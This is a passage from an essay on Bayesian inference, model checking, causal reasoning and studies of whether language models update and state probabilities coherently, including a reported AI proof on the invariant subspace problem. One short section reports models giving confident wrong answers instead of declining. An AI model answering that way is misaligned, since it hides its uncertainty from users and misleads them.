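The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the most useful learning happens when a statistician finds that a model doesn't fit and replaces it. Although Gelman routinely uses Bayesian methods, he and Shalizi reject the idea that science consists of watching the probabilities of rival models rise and fall.

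Their main example comes from Gelman's research on income and voting in the United States. The first model let some states be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When the researchers plotted the model's predictions against the survey responses, the curves did not fit. They then let the effect of income differ between states, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this second model also failed, and they had to allow more complicated curves. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

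Gelman and Shalizi imagine an ideal Bayesian agent that learns only by updating. It can discover the truth only if that truth is "always already partially believed." If every hypothesis the agent considers is false, its posterior usually concentrates on those that make the data most probable. These may be close to the truth in the respects that matter, or very far from it. If two false hypotheses make the data equally probable, the agent may switch between them forever.

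An obvious remedy, adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses, is hard to apply. To update that hypothesis's probability, we need to know how probable it makes the evidence, and it makes no definite prediction. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if we could calculate its likelihood, including the hypothesis could change the posterior a great deal.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to check models by simulation. The statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate data, and compares the result with the real data. For the factory inspector, simulated batches of ten items would contain 0.4 faulty items on average, and almost none would contain more than three. In the real batch all ten are faulty, so something is wrong with the model, even if the inspector has no other model to replace it. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric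 effect showed that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had a replacement.

*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls this approach falsificationist Bayesianism. Gelman and Shalizi cite Jaynes as an influence because he showed that we may learn most when a model fails. But they think his search for uniquely correct priors has an uninspiring record, and they treat the prior as another assumption to test.

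A stricter Bayesian can reply that checks of this kind rely on alternatives that the statistician has only half formulated. Every batch is improbable in some respect, such as the exact times at which the engine made the items, but no inspector would worry about those times. Inspectors count faults because they have a vague idea of what could make an engine produce too many. This seems right about how people choose their checks. But a vague idea has no likelihood, so the statistician still has to turn it into a definite model before applying Bayes's theorem.

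### A list of everything

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1964 to put every hypothesis that a computer can express on the list from the beginning. Imagine a computer that reads its program from tosses of a fair coin and prints zeros and ones. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\text{programs that print } x} 2^{-\text{length of program}}$$

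We count a program only up to the last toss it needs to print *x*. A program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable. To predict the next symbol, we divide the probability of *x* followed by that symbol by the probability of *x*.

Suppose that a program of 100 bits generates the sequence we are watching. This prior then guarantees the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long it gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities we gave to each symbol in turn. Every time we give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times, even in an endless sequence.

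We might want a universal method to predict nearly as well as someone who knew what was producing the data, or nearly as well as any other method. Sterkenburg distinguishes these two goals, and the guarantee here is of the first kind. It holds only if a program could produce the data.

No computer can calculate *M*. We would need to know which programs will eventually print *x*, and no general procedure can detect all the programs that run forever without printing anything. A computer can approach *M*(*x*) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there is no general way to compute how close it is. Putnam's argument shows that any method that succeeds on every computable sequence must be uncomputable.

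Solomonoff's prior also depends on the programming language, so it has an inductive bias like any other prior. Changing the language changes the length of each program by at most the length of a translator, which makes little difference in the long run. But in the short run, we can choose a language in which the strangest hypothesis has the shortest program.

The proposal answers Deutsch only for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who never has to invent a hypothesis because every computable one is already included. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Anyone with less time has to choose which hypotheses to try, and that choice seems to take imagination.

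### Learning where to look

A language model could help to make this choice. It gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every possible text has some probability, including a theory that nobody has thought of. In a very thin sense, all theories that can be written down are already on the list. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could choose from 50,257 tokens, which allow about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. Training concentrates probability on a minute fraction of these, and the hope is that this fraction contains ideas worth trying.

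Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, describes the training of language models as pure induction. Developers choose settings such as the number of layers but assume nothing about language itself, and the model infers general relationships from an enormous number of examples. Deutsch would deny that anything can learn this way. Pietsch understates the role of design, since a network's design and initial parameters determine which rules it tends to learn. But developers certainly didn't hand-code the ideas that a language model proposes.

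Mathematics is a good place to test whether such proposals can be new, because we can check them. In late 2026, a model at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, solved a problem about operators that had been open for decades. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is a flat slice through the origin, such as a line or a plane, and it is invariant if the operator keeps all its points inside it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (at least two), every operator leaves some line invariant.

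The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. The precise question is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history. In 1954, Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer is yes for an important class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended their result in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in more general spaces, but not in Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes, but withdrew it because it had a gap. Ten years later,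 Enflo also argued that the answer is yes.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that presents an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November. The operator is the limit of a series of simpler ones, built from finite blocks of growing size that each send everything to zero when applied enough times. The simpler operators have nontrivial invariant subspaces, but the proof shows that assuming the limit has one leads to a contradiction.

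Claude had an earlier construction to draw on, which it read on 5 November while working on the problem. The construction came from a result OpenAI obtained in October about subspaces that stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. Such subspaces are harder to find, so it is easier to build an operator that has none. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart using projections that commute with the operator, whereas Claude joined copies of the same block by small perturbations.

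Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, and three separate proof checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also removed the condition that the subspace is closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof failed as expected. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* that the mathematician Terence Tao read through the paper on video for more than an hour and accepted the proof.

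### What the operator tells us about invention

Claude did not need a new hypothesis in the sense of a new answer to the question, because the only possible answers were yes and no, and both had been considered for decades. But nobody had found the operator, and updating would not have produced it. A coherent reasoner who accepts the axioms is already certain of every theorem, so Bayes's theorem gives no method for finding one. This supports Gelman and Shalizi's view that invention is not part of updating, but it counts against the further claim that a machine trained on data cannot invent.

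One could object that Claude only modified OpenAI's idea, but human mathematicians also work by changing one step in somebody else's construction, and we don't usually say that they have invented nothing. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (May 2026) wrote that AI systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature, although mathematicians had begun to see glimpses of original thought in some solutions. That same month, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to Fortune (2026). If modifying known ideas can settle a question that experts had failed to settle for decades, it is hard to see how working this way limits AI in practice.

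Deutsch could reasonably say that the process looks more like conjecture and criticism than induction, since the model made guesses and the need for a proof ruled out the bad ones. But training on data made the model good at guessing, so Deutsch is wrong to treat learning from examples and creating new ideas as alternatives.

Mathematics does have a great advantage over other subjects, because a proof checker can reject a bad argument within minutes or hours, with little effort. Darwin had no such checker for natural selection, and had to decide which facts needed explaining as well as how to explain them. The operator is therefore strong evidence that a trained machine can find new ideas when the question is precise and answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence that it can do so in the sciences.

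### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The hypotheses people care about most in the sciences are often about causes. Doctors want to know what would happen if they gave a patient a drug, which can differ from what happened to the patients who took it. Jaynes carefully distinguished logical connections from causal ones, but his rules concern only the logical ones.

Judea Pearl, who did much to bring probability into artificial intelligence, later came to think that probability was not enough. He distinguishes three levels of questions. At the first level, seeing, we ask how probable recovery is among patients who took the drug. At the second, doing, we ask how probable recovery would be if we gave the drug to everyone, which Pearl writes as *P*(recovery | do(treat)). At the third, imagining otherwise, we ask whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without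 it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| Form of disease | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe | 400 | 240 | 100 | 30 |
| All | 500 | 330 | 500 | 350 |

The drug helps in both forms of the disease, raising recovery from 80 to 90 per cent in mild cases and from 30 to 60 per cent in severe ones. Yet it seems harmful overall, because 330 of the 500 treated patients recovered, so *P*(recovery | treated) is 0.66, compared with 0.70 for untreated patients. Treated patients did worse overall only because 80 per cent of them had the severe form.

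If the doctors treated everyone, half the treated patients would be mild cases and half severe. Assuming that nothing else affects both treatment and recovery, we can therefore weight the two recovery rates equally:

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{do(treat)}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

If they treated nobody, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. The drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.20, although treated patients recover less often than untreated ones.

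The same numbers could come from a trial in which doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the rows record whether a patient's blood pressure is low or high a week later, rather than whether the disease is mild or severe. Suppose the drug raises blood pressure, which makes recovery less likely. That rise is part of the drug's effect, so we should not adjust for blood pressure. *P*(recovery | do(treat)) is 0.66, compared with 0.70 without the drug, so the doctors should stop using it.

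The same counts support opposite advice, depending on which story is true. A million more patients in the same proportions would not help us choose between the stories. Suppose we knew only the counts, with the rows labelled "group 1" and "group 2", and included both stories among our hypotheses. Both make the data equally probable, so Bayes's theorem would leave the odds between them unchanged, as it did for the white and violet swans.

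Experiments settle questions at the second level but often leave the third open. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half of the patients who get the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. If a treated patient dies, the first hypothesis implies that they would have died without the drug too, and the second that they would have lived. Recovery rates cannot distinguish these hypotheses in any trial that gives each patient only one of the two treatments.

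*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are typical. According to its causal hierarchy theorem, even complete knowledge at one level almost always leaves some questions at a higher level unanswered. "Almost always" means that if we picked a causal system at random, the probability of an exception would be zero. Some causal questions can still be answered from observations if we add assumptions. We could calculate 0.75 from the hospital's records only because we assumed that the severity of the disease influenced the doctors' choices and that nothing else mattered.

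### Where causal knowledge can come from

A defender of Jaynes can put such assumptions into the premise. Suppose one proposition is that doctors choose whom to treat, and another is that treatment is assigned by coin toss. The probability of recovery for a treated patient is 0.66 given the first and 0.75 given the second. Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, so we need no special symbol for intervening. To connect them, we need the further premise that patients with the same form of the disease and the same treatment recover equally often under either arrangement.

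This reply is correct, and it shows that probability theory can represent causal reasoning. But the rules of probability do not supply the causal premise, just as they do not supply a prior that connects observed ravens with unobserved ones. Pearl's objection therefore refutes only the idea that updating on observations is enough to give us causal knowledge, whatever assumptions we start with.

A second reply applies to language models. Much of their training text describes interventions, so it gives them evidence from beyond the first level, even though they had no part in producing it. Medical journals report randomised trials, cooks describe what happened when they left out the eggs, and programmers explain which change fixed a bug. A network that learns from "we assigned the drug by lot, and 75 per cent of those who took it recovered" has received evidence about an intervention, and the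 causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out causal conclusions drawn from that evidence.

Pietsch argues that language models learn by the same logic as experimenters. An experimenter changes one circumstance at a time and sees whether the result changes. A network is trained on the same words in a vast range of contexts, and learns which words affect the next token. Pietsch calls this variational induction and traces its history through Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill.

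The comparison is helpful, but it applies to text rather than to medicine. A network can find that "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely later in a sentence, even though umbrellas don't cause rain. The network also doesn't choose what to vary, as an experimenter does. It has to rely on writers to describe causes correctly, and writers often confuse causes with correlations. A language model that can act is in a better position because it can run small experiments of its own, as when a programming agent changes one line of code and runs the tests again.

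### Testing language models on causes

A model could answer many causal questions, such as those about smoking or vaccines, by repeating what people have written, so researchers like to use invented cases. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin and colleagues described correlations among variables with names such as A, B and C and asked models whether a causal claim followed. Suppose A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other. If no other variables are involved and no effects happen to cancel out, A and C must both be causes of B. GPT-4, then the strongest model, did only slightly better than guessing.

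Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), gave the same kind of problem to newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models scored far higher than earlier ones, and higher still when the researchers divided the task into steps. Such puzzles include the causal premises, however, so a model can solve them by deduction.

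In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared how language models and people judge probabilities when two independent causes can produce the same effect. If a burglar or a passing lorry could have set off an alarm, hearing it makes both more probable, but learning that there was a lorry should make a burglar less probable again. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini often came closer to the correct pattern than people did, although they did not fully reproduce the drop in the probability of the other cause.

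GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues let models run their own experiments in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). In a game borrowed from developmental psychology, a machine lights up when the right objects are on it, and the player chooses which objects to try. The models usually succeeded when any one of the right objects was enough. They did much worse when the machine needed two objects together, even when the evidence for that rule was just as good. Adults have a similar bias. The researchers reduced the models' bias by having them write down a range of possible rules and eliminate those that the results contradicted. The models did experiment, but they tended to overlook the right hypothesis, and they did better once they had listed it. They were much weaker than the model that found the operator, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

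## Whether trained networks follow the rules of probability

A language model can have the right hypothesis among its candidates and still weigh the evidence for it badly. According to premise 3, the way learning systems weigh evidence is close enough to what the rules of probability require. This could mean several things. Training might resemble Bayesian updating, with the parameters as the unknown quantities. After training, the network might update its predictions as those rules require while it reads a single input, such as a list of coin tosses. Or the probabilities it states when people ask it questions might be consistent with one another.

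Training a network only loosely resembles Bayesian updating. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior whatever order the data arrive in, while a network that sees the same examples in a different order ends up with different parameters. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between training and Bayesian updating, but only on very small problems. Still, a training process that isn't Bayesian can produce a network that makes Bayesian predictions.

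Every language model's predictions are coherent in one narrow sense, because the probabilities it gives to passages obey the sum and product rules by construction. But this is also true of a network with random parameters and of the reasoner who never learns from black ravens. We therefore need to ask whether a trained network learns from what it has just read as an ideal updater would.

### Why training rewards good updating

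There is a good theoretical reason to expect that it does. Suppose that in some context the next toss of a coin is heads with probability *p*, and the network gives heads a probability of *q*. The average cross-entropy, or log loss, is

$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the average loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. Some other losses lack this property. If developers used the absolute difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction would be 1, and training would lead the network to overstate the probability of heads.

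Now suppose that each training sequence comes from a different coin. The coins' biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network sees only the tosses. What should it predict after heads, heads, tails? A coin with bias *θ* produces that sequence with probability *θ*²(1 − *θ*), and produces it followed by another head with probability *θ*³(1 − *θ*). Averaging both over all the coins gives

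$$p(\text{heads} \mid \text{HHT}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{1/20}{1/12} = \frac{3}{5}$$

Of 60 million sequences of four tosses, about 5 million begin with heads, heads, tails, and about 3 million of those continue with heads. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore a 3/5 chance of heads. Updating a uniform prior over the coin's bias with Bayes's theorem gives the same answer, as does Laplace's rule for two successes in three trials. The network only has to match the frequencies in its data, and doesn't need a parameter that stands for the bias or an instruction to update.

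The same argument works for any mixture of hidden sources:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{so far}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} p(\text{next} \mid \text{source, so far}) \times p(\text{source} \mid \text{so far})$$

The last factor is a posterior over sources. For text, a source might be a topic, a style or a kind of document. *Everything Is Prediction* gives essentially this formula for language models.

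### What the derivation assumes

The training data supply the prior. If nine in ten training coins had been exactly fair, the best prediction after heads, heads, tails would be about 0.51. A network trained on those coins would update correctly for coins from the same mixture but predict badly if most coins were biased. The derivation therefore assumes that new inputs come from the same mixture as the training data, which is again an inference from observed to unobserved cases.

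It also assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the right prediction in every context, and that training finds that setting. But a wrong prediction may raise the loss only slightly. Predicting 2/3, the observed frequency of heads, instead of 3/5 raises the average loss by only 0.01, and only for sequences that begin this way. Long passages of text rarely occur twice, so a network can't learn what follows them by counting. It has to generalise from similar passages, and how it does that depends on its inductive bias.

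Later training weakens the argument further, because it rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions of text. If a coin has come up heads 75 times in 100 and someone asks for a prediction of the next flip, always answering "heads" gives the best chance of being right. A model trained to be right may therefore give the word "heads" a probability near 1 without treating the coin as nearly certain to land heads.

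The derivation also does not cover statements about probability in a model's output. The best predictor of a gambler's writing will predict the gambler's mistakes, including the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

### Learning within one input

Around 2020, people noticed that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without changing their parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, followed by the words "Marie Curie was". The model's most probable continuation was "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggested that the model infers a hidden concept the examples share, here something like the pattern of short biographies, and uses it to predict what comes next.

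They proved that this works for artificial documents, each generated by a random process that depends on a hidden concept. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the right concept if that concept is distinct enough from the others, even though a list of unrelated people is an unlikely document. Small networks trained on such documents did learn in context, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this. But the proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. In the experiments, larger networks also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory does not explain. Others developed the idea over the next few years. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), one group found that transformers, the type of network used in most language models, mimic a Bayesian predictor even on kinds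 of function they were not trained on.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked instead for departures from the rules of probability. Their test uses the fact that nobody can learn about a coin by imagining more tosses. After heads, heads, tails, our ideal updater gives heads a probability of 3/5. Suppose it then invents the next toss, choosing heads with that probability. Its next prediction for heads is 4/6 if it invented heads and 3/6 if it invented tails. On average, the new prediction equals the old one, since 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

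Falck and colleagues gave several models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three biases tested. Over 100 further tosses, the predictions often drifted. With numbers from a bell curve instead of tosses, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The largest GPT-3 did better on the coins than its successors, perhaps because developers had trained the successors to follow instructions.

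Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is right if it means that the models did not treat the tosses as independent throws of one coin. But someone who suspected that the coin was slowly changing could also fail the test without breaking the rules of probability. Falck and colleagues also point out that even a rare error becomes likely over a long run. A model with a one per cent chance of error at each toss has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one error in 100 tosses.

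Later experiments with coins had mixed results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often started with poor priors but updated them roughly as Bayes's theorem requires, and that tosses in the input outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 tosses one at a time and compared its predictions with (1 + heads)/(2 + tosses), the ideal answer for a uniform prior. The predictions nearly always moved in the right direction, but those of small models often moved too little, and those of larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

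Estimates that overshoot the observed frequency are hard to blame on the prior, because every method in Carnap's family gives an answer between 1/2 and that frequency. The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation. Samanta and colleagues told the models to "Predict the next flip" and took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate. A model that answers so as to be right as often as possible should exaggerate in this way. It is harder to excuse the smaller models for giving predictions that could be visibly different when all the tosses arrived in one message, since Jaynes requires his robot to assign the same probabilities whenever it has the same information.

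A model can also be better at inferring a hidden fact without being better at using it. In another of Samanta and colleagues' tasks, the models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the user's type, but they were not reliably better at predicting how the user would rate another film.

### Teaching a network to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how language models update on evidence by having them recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one a simulated user chose. The user is one of 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences. Choosing a cheap, slow flight over a fast, expensive one makes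 it more probable that the user cares about price, and a small program can calculate the exact posterior over all 624 users.

This Bayesian program was right 58 per cent of the time on new sets of flights after one round and 81 per cent after five. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Most of the language models barely improved, and the best of them, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, reached 58 per cent.

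The researchers then trained three of the smaller models further on sample conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Before teaching | Taught with correct answers | Taught with Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
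| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the Bayesian model's educated guesses worked better than training on the correct answers. Given the derivation above, we would expect little difference with unlimited data, because a network trained on the users' actual choices could learn how often users with a given history prefer each flight. But the training set had only ten conversations for each user. The correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so much of the training signal is noise. The Bayesian guess avoids this noise because it depends only on the evidence so far.

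After this teaching, the models agreed with the Bayesian program about 80 per cent of the time. They also did better at recommending hotels and at a web-shopping task with real products, neither of which was in the sample conversations. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research's account of the work, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) take this improvement as a sign that the models had learned principles of Bayesian inference and not only facts about flights. The transfer supports this, although the new tasks still consisted of inferring someone's tastes from their choices.

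Agreement in behaviour does not show whether anything inside the network resembles a belief. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the taught versions of Gemma. On their test, the version taught with Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the Bayesian program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version taught with correct answers. When the version taught with Bayesian guesses disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice over its third.

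The researchers trained simple read-outs, called probes, to recover the program's probabilities for the user's preferences from the network's internal activity. The probes succeeded from the middle layers onwards, and worked better on the version taught with Bayesian guesses. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the researchers also changed the activity. Inserting a different belief about the user shifted the recommendations, though no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. Copying beliefs from the Bayesian-taught version into the other one made its recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than those of the Bayesian-taught version. In this small domain, the network holds something like a posterior, and its recommendations partly depend on it.

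### Gathering evidence and combining it

A reasoner often has to choose which evidence to look for as well as draw a conclusion from it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, separated the two using a game. The player faces four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. Some buttons are covered on some rounds, so players can't always press the one they want. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to say which button is the odd one.

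Each red multiplies the likelihood that a button is the odd one, relative to the others, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One green therefore cancels almost three reds, which is easy to misjudge. For these numbers, the best strategy is always to press the most probable button available, which finds the odd one in 67.8 per cent of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment, playing 100 games each, found it in about 61 per cent, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini.

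To find out why players did worse than the best strategy, Guiomar and colleagues took the presses each player had made and calculated how often an ideal updater would have succeeded with the same evidence. The gap between the best strategy and the ideal updater is the loss from choosing buttons poorly, and the gap between the ideal updater and the player is the loss from using the results poorly. Letting eight models reason at length before answering reduced the loss from poor use of results by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. With this reasoning, several models used the evidence at least as well as people did, but all of them were worse than people at choosing what to press. Much newer models may have closed that gap, but the result shows that a system can be good at updating, which is all that Bayes's theorem covers, and still be poor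 at choosing what evidence to gather.

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked 25 to 30 people to judge how likely each of 210 everyday conclusions was, given a premise. People's answers varied, and eight reasoning models failed to reproduce the spread. This difference from people is not necessarily a mistake, because premise 3 concerns the rules of probability, and those rules do not require answers to vary the way people's do.

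### Do stated probabilities fit together?

Whatever happens inside a network, people mostly rely on what it says. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 about pairs of future events, such as cold and rain on a random day in England. They put each question separately and then combined the answers in ways that should give zero. For example, the probability of "A or B" should equal the probability of A plus the probability of "B without A", so

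$$p(A) + p(B \text{ and not } A) - p(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Combining the models' answers typically gave a total above zero, as it does with people's answers. When a combination had as many minus signs as plus signs, the errors tended to cancel, as they also do for people. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement in which people estimate a probability by imagining a few cases and combining the result with a prior centred on 1/2. Suppose the true values in the equation are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and someone imagines ten cases for each, then adds one success and one failure for the prior. On average, the answers are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, so the equation gives 0.08 instead of 0. Each adjustment is sensible Bayesian estimation on its own, but the three answers together break the sum rule. Incoherent answers are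 therefore weak evidence that they were produced without Bayesian updating.

In an early experiment reported in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that small models gradually became more coherent when trained further on texts they had generated themselves.

The best test of current models is in Potash's *Latent Coherence* (October 2026). It uses the law of total probability, which follows from the sum and product rules. Suppose a source makes a claim, and we think the source is careful with probability 0.7 and careless otherwise. If we think the claim is true with probability 0.9 when the source is careful and 0.4 when it is careless, we have to give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so it could not adjust one answer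 to fit another. The model had to judge the source from the source's record.

| Model | Average gap between direct answer and calculation | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

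Gaps are measured in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. On the artificial problems, all the models were almost perfectly coherent when the text stated every number. They also passed a causal version, which required calculating the effect of imposing a treatment, as in the hospital example. The large gaps appeared when the text used words like "usually" and the claim combined several parts. In those cases the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

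Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. On particular questions, the gaps for Gemini, Haiku and DeepSeek persisted across wordings, so their judgements really did conflict. Longer chains of reasoning made no clear difference.

Every model's direct answers were further from the truth than from its own calculation, as we should expect if coherence is only part of good judgement. Within each model, questions with larger gaps between the direct answer and the calculation also tended to have larger errors, because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. Users can therefore check for incoherence to find unreliable answers even when they don't know the truth.

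### Guessing

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the things they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. Coherence doesn't guarantee this. Someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.5 each every day is coherent, but not calibrated if it rains on three days in ten.

Tests of factual knowledge indirectly show how models handle uncertainty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026 this rate was 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, ranks the later GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. Accuracy alone does not measure how well a model handles uncertainty,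 because it counts only the right answers.

Guessing does not break any rule of probability. If wrong answers are not penalized, a guess can raise the expected score and never lowers it. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 1/2. The rate therefore reflects what developers rewarded as well as the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. But a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt does not show the user any uncertainty the model has, and a person who regularly answered this way would seem a poor judge of evidence.

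### How close is close enough?

No machine or person always obeys the rules of probability, so premise 3 can be true only if it allows for some error. People scored 47 per cent in the flight task, where an ideal updater scored 81, and their stated probabilities break the sum rule in the same direction as GPT-4's. If people count as reasoners, reasoning must be compatible with errors of this size.

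De Finetti's bets are one way to measure an error. If a model's direct answer differs from its calculation by 1.5 percentage points, an opponent who bets against both is sure to win 1.5 cents for each dollar of promised payout. This loss is small, and probably less than the model would lose by being wrong about the facts. With a gap of 20 points, the answer depends so much on how we ask the question that we can hardly say the model has a single estimate.

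By this measure, premise 3 is true of only some learning systems. The best models of late 2026 come close enough when a problem is small and well defined. Weaker models released at about the same time don't come close enough when the evidence is verbal and the claim has several parts. Only models answered Potash's questions, so we can't say how people would have done. The experiments also favour problems with a known correct answer, since researchers need one to measure the error. Most questions people ask language models have no such answer, so for those the case for premise 3 depends on assuming that the models handle evidence much as they did in the tests.

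## What makes an inference reasoning

The tests with coins, flights and stated probabilities compare a model's answers with those of an ideal updater. Under Premise 4, anything that follows the correct rules closely enough is reasoning, but even a sieve can produce the results that Bayes's theorem requires.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

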